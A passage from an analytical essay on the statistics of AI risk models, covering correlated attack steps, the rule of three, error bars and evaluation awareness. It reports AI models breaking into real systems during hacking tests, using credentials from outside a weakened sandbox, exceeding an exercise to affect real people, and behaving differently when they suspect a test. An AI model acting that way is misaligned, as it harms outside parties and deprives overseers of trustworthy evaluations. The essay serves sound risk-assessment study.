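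Links can also make the true risk lower than an estimate that assumes independence. If an attacker needs only one of three routes to work, and each has a 30% chance, the total is 66% if the routes are independent. With the same split between a highly capable AI model and a weaker one, it is 46%, because the routes tend to fail together. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) reports that simulations that assumed independence understated the worst-case risk when nothing was known about the links, and overstated the true risk when the inputs were highly correlated.

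The simplest remedy is to ask experts for the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded, as Murray and colleagues do. In the example, an attacker who has completed the first step is probably using a highly capable AI model. The second step therefore has a 66% chance, the third 78%, and the last two about 80% each. Multiplying these by the first step's 30% gives 9.8% again. However, an expert has to raise her opinion of the AI model after each success, and she can easily answer 30% five times instead.

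An analyst can also put the shared cause into the model. For the five steps, this requires the chance of high capability and two success rates per step, or eleven numbers in total. SaferAI's method does part of this, because its experts give every estimate for a fixed level of AI capability. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the link between the success rate and the number of attackers, although more criminals would probably try if more attempts succeeded.

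If nobody can identify a shared cause, the analyst can use a copula, a function that sets how strongly the inputs move together without changing the distribution of any one of them. The number of links to estimate grows quickly, from ten pairs for five inputs to 45 for ten, and the strength of each link is usually another guess. Changing such a guess can greatly change the result. If a highly capable AI model made each step 60% likely rather than 80%, and each step still averaged 30%, the attack's chance of success would fall from 9.8% to 2.3%. Jackson and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in these added numbers can defeat the purpose of adding them.

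The last option is to assume nothing about the links and calculate the widest possible range. If five steps each have a 30% chance of success, their joint probability could be anywhere from zero, if no attempt completes all five, to 30%, if they always succeed or fail together. Mathematicians call these limits Fréchet bounds. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) extends them to inputs whose own distributions are only partly known. Its worked example is about how many imported animals to test for a disease when an outbreak could cost from 5 to 20 million. Analyses that ignored or simplified the links gave ranges that were too narrow.

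A range from zero to 30% is correct but usually too wide to settle a decision. The bounds are more useful when every step is likely. If five steps each have a 90% chance, their joint probability is between 50% and 90%, so an analyst who wrongly assumes independence and gets 59% is off by at most 31 percentage points.

### Missing scenarios

SaferAI's cyber study modelled only nine of the many possible scenarios. Omitted scenarios can only add to the damage. Participants at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues suggested that many current methods therefore give a lower bound on the total risk.

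A risk estimate that omits some scenarios can be treated as a lower bound only if it doesn't overestimate the scenarios it includes. Suppose a model puts yearly damage at $300 million, but its experts overrated the attackers and the true figure for those scenarios is $100 million. If the missing scenarios add another $50 million, the true total is $150 million, half of the supposed lower bound.

Expected damages from different scenarios can be added whether or not the scenarios are linked, but adding their probabilities can overstate the chance of harm. For two scenarios with a 30% chance each, the sum is 60%, but the chance that at least one happens is 51% if they are independent and only 30% if they always happen together.

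How much missing scenarios matter depends on the decision. Suppose a regulator's limit is a 5% chance of some harm. If a sound estimate for the modelled scenarios is 8%, the total risk is over the limit whatever the model leaves out. If the estimate is 2%, the total could still be above or below the limit. An incomplete model can therefore show that a risk is too high, but not that it is acceptable.

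Jackson and colleagues think lower bounds may be good enough for choosing between safeguards. That is usually right, except for safeguards that attackers can get round by switching methods. A filter that prevents most of the damage in the modelled scenarios may just push criminals towards a method that nobody modelled.

The missing scenarios are also likely to be novel. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours attacks that were common in the past, while experts have suggested new ones, such as AI agents attacking self-driving cars with AI-written worms. They consider this bias acceptable because their estimates cover only the next twelve months, when novel attacks will probably make up a small share of all attacks. This seems fair for cybercrime over one year, but it would be a poor assumption for a five-year estimate or for loss of control over AI, which has no record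 of common cases to choose from.

A risk estimate can miss very large losses even in the scenarios it covers. The ranges in SaferAI's method describe uncertainty about the average, not the full spread of outcomes, so the team expects to underestimate risks in which a few enormous losses account for most of the damage. The team recommends modelling those risks separately.

One remedy is to add a "leak" term, the probability that the harm happens by some route outside the model. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. If two modelled routes have chances of 10% and 5%, a leak of 1% raises the total only from 14.5% to 15.4%. But if the routes have chances of 0.01% and 0.005%, the same leak raises the total from 0.015% to just over 1%, nearly seventy times as high. The size of the leak is a guess, though past events sometimes suggest an upper limit. If biological attacks could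 easily happen by some unknown route, there would probably have been more of them by now, but that limit applies only to past AI models and attackers.

### Flawed arguments

A leak term allows for missing routes, but the reasoning behind a model can fail in other ways. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report gives a risk of one in a billion, this is the risk if the report's own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The full probability is then

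P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a developer calculates a risk of one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk in that case is one in a thousand. The full probability is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

or eleven in a million. Ten of those eleven come from the possibility of a mistake, so refining the original calculation would barely change the total.

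A 1% chance of a serious mistake is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital studies suggest that about 1–2% of drug doses are wrong, even though lives depend on them.

A model can leave out something important even when the theory is sound and the arithmetic is correct. In 1954, American physicists expected a nuclear test, Castle Bravo, to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model neglected the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

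Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an error. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. AI risk models have fewer steps, but most of those steps rely on judgement.

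The obvious objection to the formula is that its last two inputs are guesses. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) puts the chance of an error in the safety assessment for another accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, at something like one in 10 or one in 100. In the developer's case, using one in 10 would raise the total from eleven in a million to about a hundred in a million. The risk if the argument is wrong is even harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues concede that nobody really knows what value to use for the collider.

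*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that doing nothing is also a choice, however rough the probabilities. Forecasters gave a similar reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials either. This argument is a good reason not to ignore the possibility of error, but it doesn't make anyone's guess more accurate.

A better answer is to use the formula to work out how low the risk must be if the argument is wrong. If the limit is ten in a million and the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, that risk must be below about 0.09%. The developer must then defend that figure or find a stronger argument. Ord and colleagues did this calculation for the Large Hadron Collider. With a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a one-in-10,000 chance of a flawed argument, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and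 they saw no substantive argument for a figure that low.

Allowing for mistakes nearly always raises a risk estimate of one in a million, because there is hardly any room for the true risk to be lower. It may not raise an estimate of 25%, which could be wrong in either direction. Finding a flaw in a safety case also doesn't necessarily mean that the risk is higher. After the Brookhaven accelerator had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that its safety case relied on the Earth's survival so far, which any living observer would see however dangerous the universe was. When they corrected for this, their upper limit on the risk was lower than the previous one, at under one in a trillion per year.

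The most effective remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If it also has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01%, and the developer's total falls from 11 in a million to 1.1 in a million. Physicists did something similar for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, arguing that any black holes would decay, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge that makes them easy to stop, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed certain dense stars. Independent arguments about AI are harder to find. Two risk models that use the same experts or the same benchmark may well share a mistake, and the chance that both are wrong could then be close to 1%.

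### Averaging uncertain products

Even a sound model can produce very different headline figures from the same survey answers. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a contest entry, Alex Bates estimates the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 1.6%, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence. Bates surveyed 42 people with an interest in AI risk about six steps that lead to such a catastrophe. The average answers ranged from 57%, for the AI becoming powerful enough to disempower humanity, to 97%, for strong incentives to build it. Multiplying the six averages gives a risk of 18.7%.

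Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers and repeat this 5,000 times. The results can be averaged in several ways, including the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average), the median (the middle result) and the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers). Bates took the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p), and converted it back to a probability.

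| How to combine the survey answers | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Ask for the total directly and average | 23.2% |
| Average each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean | 2.3% |
| Mix answers from different people, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.7% |
| Mix answers from different people, then take the median | just under 3% |
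| Mix answers from different people, then take the geometric mean | 1.6% |

Bates explains that the low figures arise because one answer of 1% makes the whole product tiny, and no high answer can make up for it, since a probability can't exceed 100%. About half of the 5,000 results were below 3%, while about one in twenty was 50% or more.

Readers of the essay raised two objections. The first was that mixing answers from different people treats the steps as independent. One reader imagined an optimist who gives each step 10% and a pessimist who gives each 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, with an arithmetic mean of 47%. Mixing their answers creates combinations that neither person believes, and lowers the arithmetic mean to 2.6% because most combinations contain at least two of the optimist's answers. In the actual survey, mixing had a smaller effect, lowering the arithmetic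 mean from 17.3% to 9.7%.

The second objection, that the geometric mean is the wrong average for a decision, is correct. In the earlier example, a $100 million delay would prevent a possible $1 billion loss, so it is worthwhile if the probability of that loss is above 10%. If the probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%, the arithmetic mean is about 15%. Going ahead would then cost about $150 million on average, so the delay is worthwhile. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 2%, so an official who relied on it would go ahead and lose about $50 million more, on average, than one who chose the delay.

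The median is instead useful for judging whether the risk is more likely to be above or below some limit. Bates makes such a judgement in claiming that we probably live in a world with a risk below 3%. This claim is compatible with an average of 9.7%, and it doesn't mean that anyone should act as though the risk were 3%.

The geometric mean is better suited to pooling several forecasters' estimates of the same event. One reply cited two large comparisons in which the geometric mean did better than the arithmetic mean or the median, but recommended the arithmetic mean when the estimates come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, as in the delay example. The geometric mean is also sensitive to a few very low answers. It rose from 1.6% to about 7% when Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers for each step.

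Bates is more convincing in arguing that the spread of results matters as well as the average. In the delay example, someone who could find out whether the probability was 0.1% or 30% would pay for the delay only if it was 30%. This would cut the average cost from $100 million to about $50 million, so the research needed to find out would be worth nearly $50 million. If the probability were already known to be 15%, the same research would be worth nothing.

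### Detail and robustness

The 1.6% estimate may be so low partly because of the number of steps. If six numbers are drawn at random between 10% and 90%, they average 50%, and their product averages 1.6%. With ten numbers, the average product is 0.1%. These inputs contain no information about AI, yet the result looks like a reassuring estimate. Some readers also doubted that all of Bates's steps were necessary, since researchers might build a dangerous AI out of curiosity even without strong incentives. Including an unnecessary step lowers the estimate without good reason.

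Splitting an attack into more steps also means that experts have to estimate each step more precisely. If they can estimate the probability of a whole attack to within a factor of three, they would have to estimate each of five steps to within a factor of about 1.6 to do equally well, assuming their errors are independent. If they tend to be wrong in the same direction at every step, they would have to estimate each one to within about 25%. Very few estimates of what criminals will do with a new AI model are that good. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their workshop doubted whether the available data justify much complexity. They also warn that a detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy when its results depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions.

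Detail is still useful where there is evidence for it. Murray and colleagues sensibly avoid splitting a step when data exist for its overall result but not for the mechanisms behind it. For example, if incident records show how often phishing emails get attackers into a company's network, splitting that step into writing the email, getting it past the filter and persuading someone to click would replace one measurement with three guesses.

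Jackson and colleagues suggest keeping several models with different structures instead of looking for the best one. A simple model and a detailed one may produce estimates of yearly damage that differ by a factor of ten and still show the same safeguard preventing the most damage. A company could then buy that safeguard without knowing which estimate is right, although the agreement would mean little if both models were based on the same guess.

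## How small a risk test results can establish

Measurements can replace some of the guesses in a risk model. For instance, a developer can send an AI model thousands of dangerous requests and count how often it helps. If it never does, its failure rate is probably low, but the number of requests limits how low a rate the developer can claim.

### The rule of three

Suppose an AI model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

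(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

When *n* trials produce no failures, statisticians use the rule of three to say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. If the rate were higher, *n* trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03% at 95% confidence. If people use the AI model a million times a day, that allows up to 300 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show it. Showing that there is less than one failure a day would take three million trials without a failure. A single failure among the 10,000 would raise the limit to about 0.047%, or roughly 470 failures a day.

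Whether 300 failures a day is acceptable depends on what the failures are. A shop could accept a chatbot that is rude to 300 customers a day, but no developer should release an AI model that might give 300 people a day useful help with a biological weapon. But the failure rate is only one input to the risk, since most people who get a dangerous answer can't or won't act on it.

### Lessons from aircraft software

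Engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did, because aviation rules allow some systems at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such software runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

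The two NASA researchers also examined ways to shorten the test, such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Common bugs show up early, so the remaining ones are rare and take increasingly long to find.

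Another approach is to have several teams write the program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if some inputs are difficult for every team, the two might fail together once in ten million hours, and a test lasting 100 years would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

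Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. If you start with no opinion about the failure rate and then see *t₀* hours without a failure, the probability of another *t* hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 hours will also be free of failures, but only a 0.1% chance that the next million will be. To have an even chance of another billion hours without a failure, you would need to have seen a billion already.

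AI developers are in a better position in some ways, because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once and can afford to test it on a few million short requests. But Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (2011) that cheaper testing makes other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the answers are checked correctly. If an automatic grader misses half of a model's failures, 10,000 trials with nothing flagged are consistent with up to 600 failures a day instead of 300.

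A 2026 search by Anthropic shows how such a check can fail. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, which included a fourth incident. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and nothing else as serious.

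### What earlier evidence can add

A developer who wants to claim a lower failure rate than testing supports needs other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini show that this evidence would have to be very strong. An analyst who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing must essentially already believe this before the test begins.

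A company's track record is one possible source of such confidence. If its methods have produced a sufficiently reliable product *n* times out of *n*, and you had no opinion beforehand, the chance that they will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in a row give 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next product falls short. Mathematical proofs can add more confidence, but they apply to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. A more basic obstacle for AI models is that nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer.

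The most promising source for AI is experience with earlier models. Engineers often gain confidence in a new machine because it differs only slightly from one that has worked for years, and AI developers have extensive records of how their previous models behaved. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody can measure how similar two programs are in the ways that matter for reliability. Closely related AI models can behave very differently. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported on tests for which Anthropic had deliberately weakened a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while its successor Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. An analyst who had predicted the newer model's rate from the older one's would have overestimated it by a factor of more than ten.

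Expert judgement has to fill the remaining gap, and Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider this inevitable. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, but has no view about how often it fails if she is wrong. In the worst case, if she is wrong, the system fails every time, so the overall chance of failure on any one use is about 1.01%. Nearly all of that comes from her 1% doubt, just as the chance of a flawed argument accounted for most of the risk in the calculation by Ord and colleagues.

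Engineers disagree about what to do when testing can't establish the required reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a safety standard that offers no guidance on predicting reliability from the development process, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. He adds that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

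Littlewood and Strigini also say that the limit depends on the system and the evidence, and reject the idea that their work fixes it at a value such as one failure in 10,000 uses. They object to people citing their argument to justify approving software without any figure. They think a calculation that shows limited grounds for confidence is useful because the public can see from it how much is unknown. Reporting that calculation is better than dropping the number, and this is equally true for an AI developer who has run 10,000 trials without a failure and wants to call a model safe.

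### Error bars on evaluations

Most tests of AI models find some failures, and the measured failure rate then differs from the true rate by chance. The usual measure of this sampling error is the standard error, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a rate *p* in *n* independent trials. In 95% of such tests, the true rate is within about two standard errors of the measured rate.

In the sandbox tests, Claude Opus 5.5 used outside credentials or files in 3.3% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. These percentages aren't enough to tell whether the models differ without knowing how many trials each one had.

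| Trials per model | Standard error of the difference | 95% range for the true difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.79 points | −1.3 to +1.7 points |
| 10,000 | 0.25 points | −0.3 to +0.7 points |
| 100,000 | 0.08 points | +0.05 to +0.35 points |

With 1,000 trials each, the gap of 0.2 percentage points is a quarter of its standard error, so there is no reason from this test to think Mythos 5.2 is the safer of the two. Each model would need about 60,000 trials before chance alone was unlikely to produce a gap of this size. By contrast, 100 trials each would be plenty to show that both models do better than Mythos 5, which had a failure rate of 39%. Anyone who publishes a failure rate should therefore publish the number of trials beside it.

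The number of trials can also be misleading, because repeated runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results. Running 100 scenarios ten times each therefore gives less information than running 1,000 different scenarios once each. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5, the 1,000 runs give about as much information as 180 independent ones, and the standard error of the difference rises from 0.79 to about 1.8 points.

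*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to apply standard statistics to language model tests so that researchers can report how precise their results are. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) includes a checklist covering whether results have error bars, what variation the bars capture and how researchers calculated them. The checklist also includes a warning against symmetric bars that imply impossible values. For example, one failure in 100 trials gives a rate of 1%, and two standard errors either side gives a range from −1% to 3%. A more exact method gives 0.03% to 5.4%. With no failures, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which would wrongly imply that the test had proved the model never fails, so the rule of three is needed instead.

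Developers don't always report whether a difference between test results could be due to chance. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model's election integrity results as slightly lower than its predecessor's but "within the margin of error". It also reports a slightly lower rate of harmless responses to single requests, without indicating whether that difference could be due to chance.

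### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

The rule of three uses only whether each trial passed or failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each trial by measuring how close it came to failing. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model might refuse the same request 999 times and answer it once. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability, and estimate it by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text.

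They then forecast how high this probability will be for the worst request in a much larger set. For this they use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods worse than any on record. It shows that the highest values from many kinds of distribution follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score

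ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and take the ten highest scores in the test. If 1/n of all requests score at least ψ, the Gumbel pattern implies that for high scores

ln(1/n) ≈ aψ + b

This is the equation of a straight line. The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten scores and extend the line to larger values of *n*.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests and finds that one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01% and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1% (these figures are invented). The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 9.2 and 6.9, so the second is a quarter lower than the first. On the straight line, the negative logarithm falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests.

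| Number of requests | −ln p for the worst request | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.9 | 2% |

Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly have found no harmful answers. Yet according to the forecast, a set of 100,000 requests will probably contain one that gets a harmful answer about one time in 50. Even without such a request, many small risks can add up to a large one. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-20,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99%.

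Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, were too low 72% of the time.

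These are good results for such a difficult task, but the errors are still large. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than a factor of ten. Most of these misses involved very small probabilities, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. In a more realistic test with whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

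The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether an AI model would seek power or resist being switched off. Jones and colleagues varied the instructions a business might give the model and forecast the highest probability of a bad choice, with an average error of five percentage points. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

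The forecasts hold only if the tested requests come from the same distribution as the real ones and the straight line continues beyond the data. The line depends on only ten scores, so an unusual sample can tilt it. Jones and colleagues checked it over at most three orders of magnitude and think it could extend to billions of requests. Going from 1,000 test requests to a billion would span six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight over that range. It is still a shorter extrapolation than titotal's, which spans seven orders of magnitude from terrorist attacks to human extinction.

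### Tests that differ from real use

All these calculations assume that the test resembles real use. Littlewood and Strigini note that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. Suppose that 1% of an AI model's million daily uses involve a task that the test left out, such as managing a company's servers, and that the model fails in 5% of those uses. That alone causes 500 failures a day, although 10,000 trials without a failure seemed to rule out more than 300 a day. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can usually list the possible kinds of failure in advance and test for them, but as Jackson and colleagues observe, this isn't possible for AI models that people use for almost anything.

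The setting can greatly change a failure rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave to Mythos 5, which had internet access but not the usual safeguards against cyber misuse. In 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% range of roughly 11% to 35%), the model took actions that went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. That range applies only to runs of this exercise and not to the ordinary work people give AI models.

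A related problem is deciding which transcripts to count when calculating a rate. In Anthropic's search for break-ins, three incidents among the first 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, while four among 481 million is about one in 120 million. Most of the added transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything, so the second rate is less reassuring than it looks.

A test can also become too easy. Capability tests are most useful for showing that an AI model can't do something dangerous, but they can't show this once the model can solve most of the tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. In September, METR (2026) relied mainly on a single task and information from Anthropic to conclude that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, at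 tasks with checkable answers. METR later published an assessment that drew on much more internal information. These judgements may well be right, but with so few hard tasks left, they depend less on test scores and more on what the developer discloses.

Users also adapt. The rule of three assumes a fixed failure rate, but someone who wants a harmful answer will keep looking for a request that works, and others can copy it. The failure rate then rises even though the AI model hasn't changed, and developers can lower it again by blocking the request. The result of a pre-release test therefore applies only to the mix of requests at one moment. Jones and colleagues expressly leave out attackers who learn from the model's answers.

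### Models that suspect a test

AI models can increasingly tell when someone is testing them. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 in 96% of cases considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, its failure rate in the test will be lower than in real use.

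Suppose an AI model passes 10,000 trials without a failure but suspects that it is being tested in 96% of them. If suspicion makes it behave well, only the other 400 trials show how it behaves when it thinks its actions are real. By the rule of three, its failure rate in real use could then be as high as 0.75%, rather than 0.03%. At a million uses a day, that is up to 7,500 failures a day instead of 300.

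A measured rate becomes just as hard to interpret. If Mythos 5.2 had also suspected a test in 96% of the sandbox scenarios, its overall rate of 3.1% would be compatible with any rate from zero to about 78% in the 4% where it did not suspect one. The error bar around 3.1% would not reflect this uncertainty, because it covers only sampling error.

However, a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more relevant measure from Anthropic's system card. Investigators examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 in audit transcripts, and an AI judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of them. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. If 43% of the 10,000 clean trials were unusable for this reason, the remaining 5,700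 would still put an upper bound on failures of about 530 a day, far below 7,500.

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. This is a fair criticism, because awareness can also make behaviour worse. In the break-ins that Anthropic investigated, the test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when it was actually connected to real systems. A model that believes nothing is real may do things that it would refuse to do otherwise, and its failure rate in tests would then be too high.

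Experts disagree about how much it matters that models may recognise when they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. In AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, the experts disagreed about whether scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving provide meaningful evidence. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that test awareness may be more common than it believes.

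With this much disagreement, an analyst shouldn't assume that a model behaves the same way in tests and in deployment, and running more trials of the same kind won't show whether it does. A larger sample helps only if she can identify the cases in which the model did not detect that it was being tested, and if those cases resemble real use. They may not, since the scenarios least likely to be detected as tests may also give the model the least incentive to misbehave.

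Records of real use are better evidence, because real use gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested, but the rule of three applies to them too. If an AI model is used a million times a day and fails once in ten million uses, the developer would have to check every use for a month to be 95% sure of seeing a failure.

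## Checking an estimate of an event that has never happened

An insurer can check its flood damage model against decades of flood records. If towns with a predicted 1% yearly chance of flooding flood about once in 20 years, the model needs fixing. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop on AI risk models with 22 experts, point out that no such records exist for AI catastrophes. Validating a risk model requires comparing it with outcomes, but the model is meant to help people prevent those outcomes.

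The workshop didn't resolve this dilemma. Jackson and colleagues reply that a risk model doesn't have to predict the future perfectly, as long as it gives decision-makers enough information to act reasonably. That standard is fair, but a model that is wrong by a factor of a hundred may not meet it, and someone still has to check whether the error is that large. Researchers can still do partial validation, which means testing single parts of a risk model when nobody can test the whole.

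### Backtesting on smaller incidents

For harms that happen every year, such as ransomware or fraud, an analyst can run a risk model on a past year and compare its estimate with the harm that occurred. A large mismatch would show that the model is wrong, but a match is weaker evidence than it looks, because errors in different inputs can cancel out.

Suppose a model assumes that 20 criminal groups each attack ten times a year and succeed 5% of the time, which gives ten successful attacks a year. In reality, there are 100 groups that also attack ten times a year each but succeed 1% of the time. This also gives ten, so the model passes the backtest. If AI then adds two percentage points to every group's success rate, the model predicts 14 successful attacks a year, but the real number is 30.

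Good records are also scarce. Jackson and colleagues report that sources differ widely on how much damage an incident did, and that the portals that track software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part. An analyst may therefore be able to check the total damage but not the share that AI caused. As criminals come to use AI routinely, figures for attacks without it will also become harder to find. Trials with recruited participants may then be the only way to measure uplift.

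### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that stand in for parts of making a virus. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

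The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, explains that one or two lucky participants can change such a result substantially. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18.

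The range is so wide because few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a pooled analysis of all five estimated the effect on a typical task at 1.42 (range 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers added that analysis because of the low success rates, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

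The trial helps estimate only one input to a risk model, the probability that a novice who attempts the laboratory work completes it. It provides no evidence about how many people would try or how much harm would follow. The researchers also supplied the equipment and materials, so the trial did not test whether novices could obtain them.

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and biology experts to estimate the same input (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Their median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 percentage points. The trial found a loss of 1.4 points, with a 95% range of roughly −10 to +7. Among 100 novices, the forecasts imply 15 extra successes at this stage, while the trial suggests no more than about seven. An analyst who relied on the forecasts should lower that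 input by at least half.

However, the forecasts also imply that AI multiplies the success rate by 2.25, which the trial doesn't rule out because its range is 0.24 to 2.62. A risk model that applies this ratio to some other baseline could still use it. Whether the trial contradicts the experts' forecasts therefore depends on how the analyst expressed the input.

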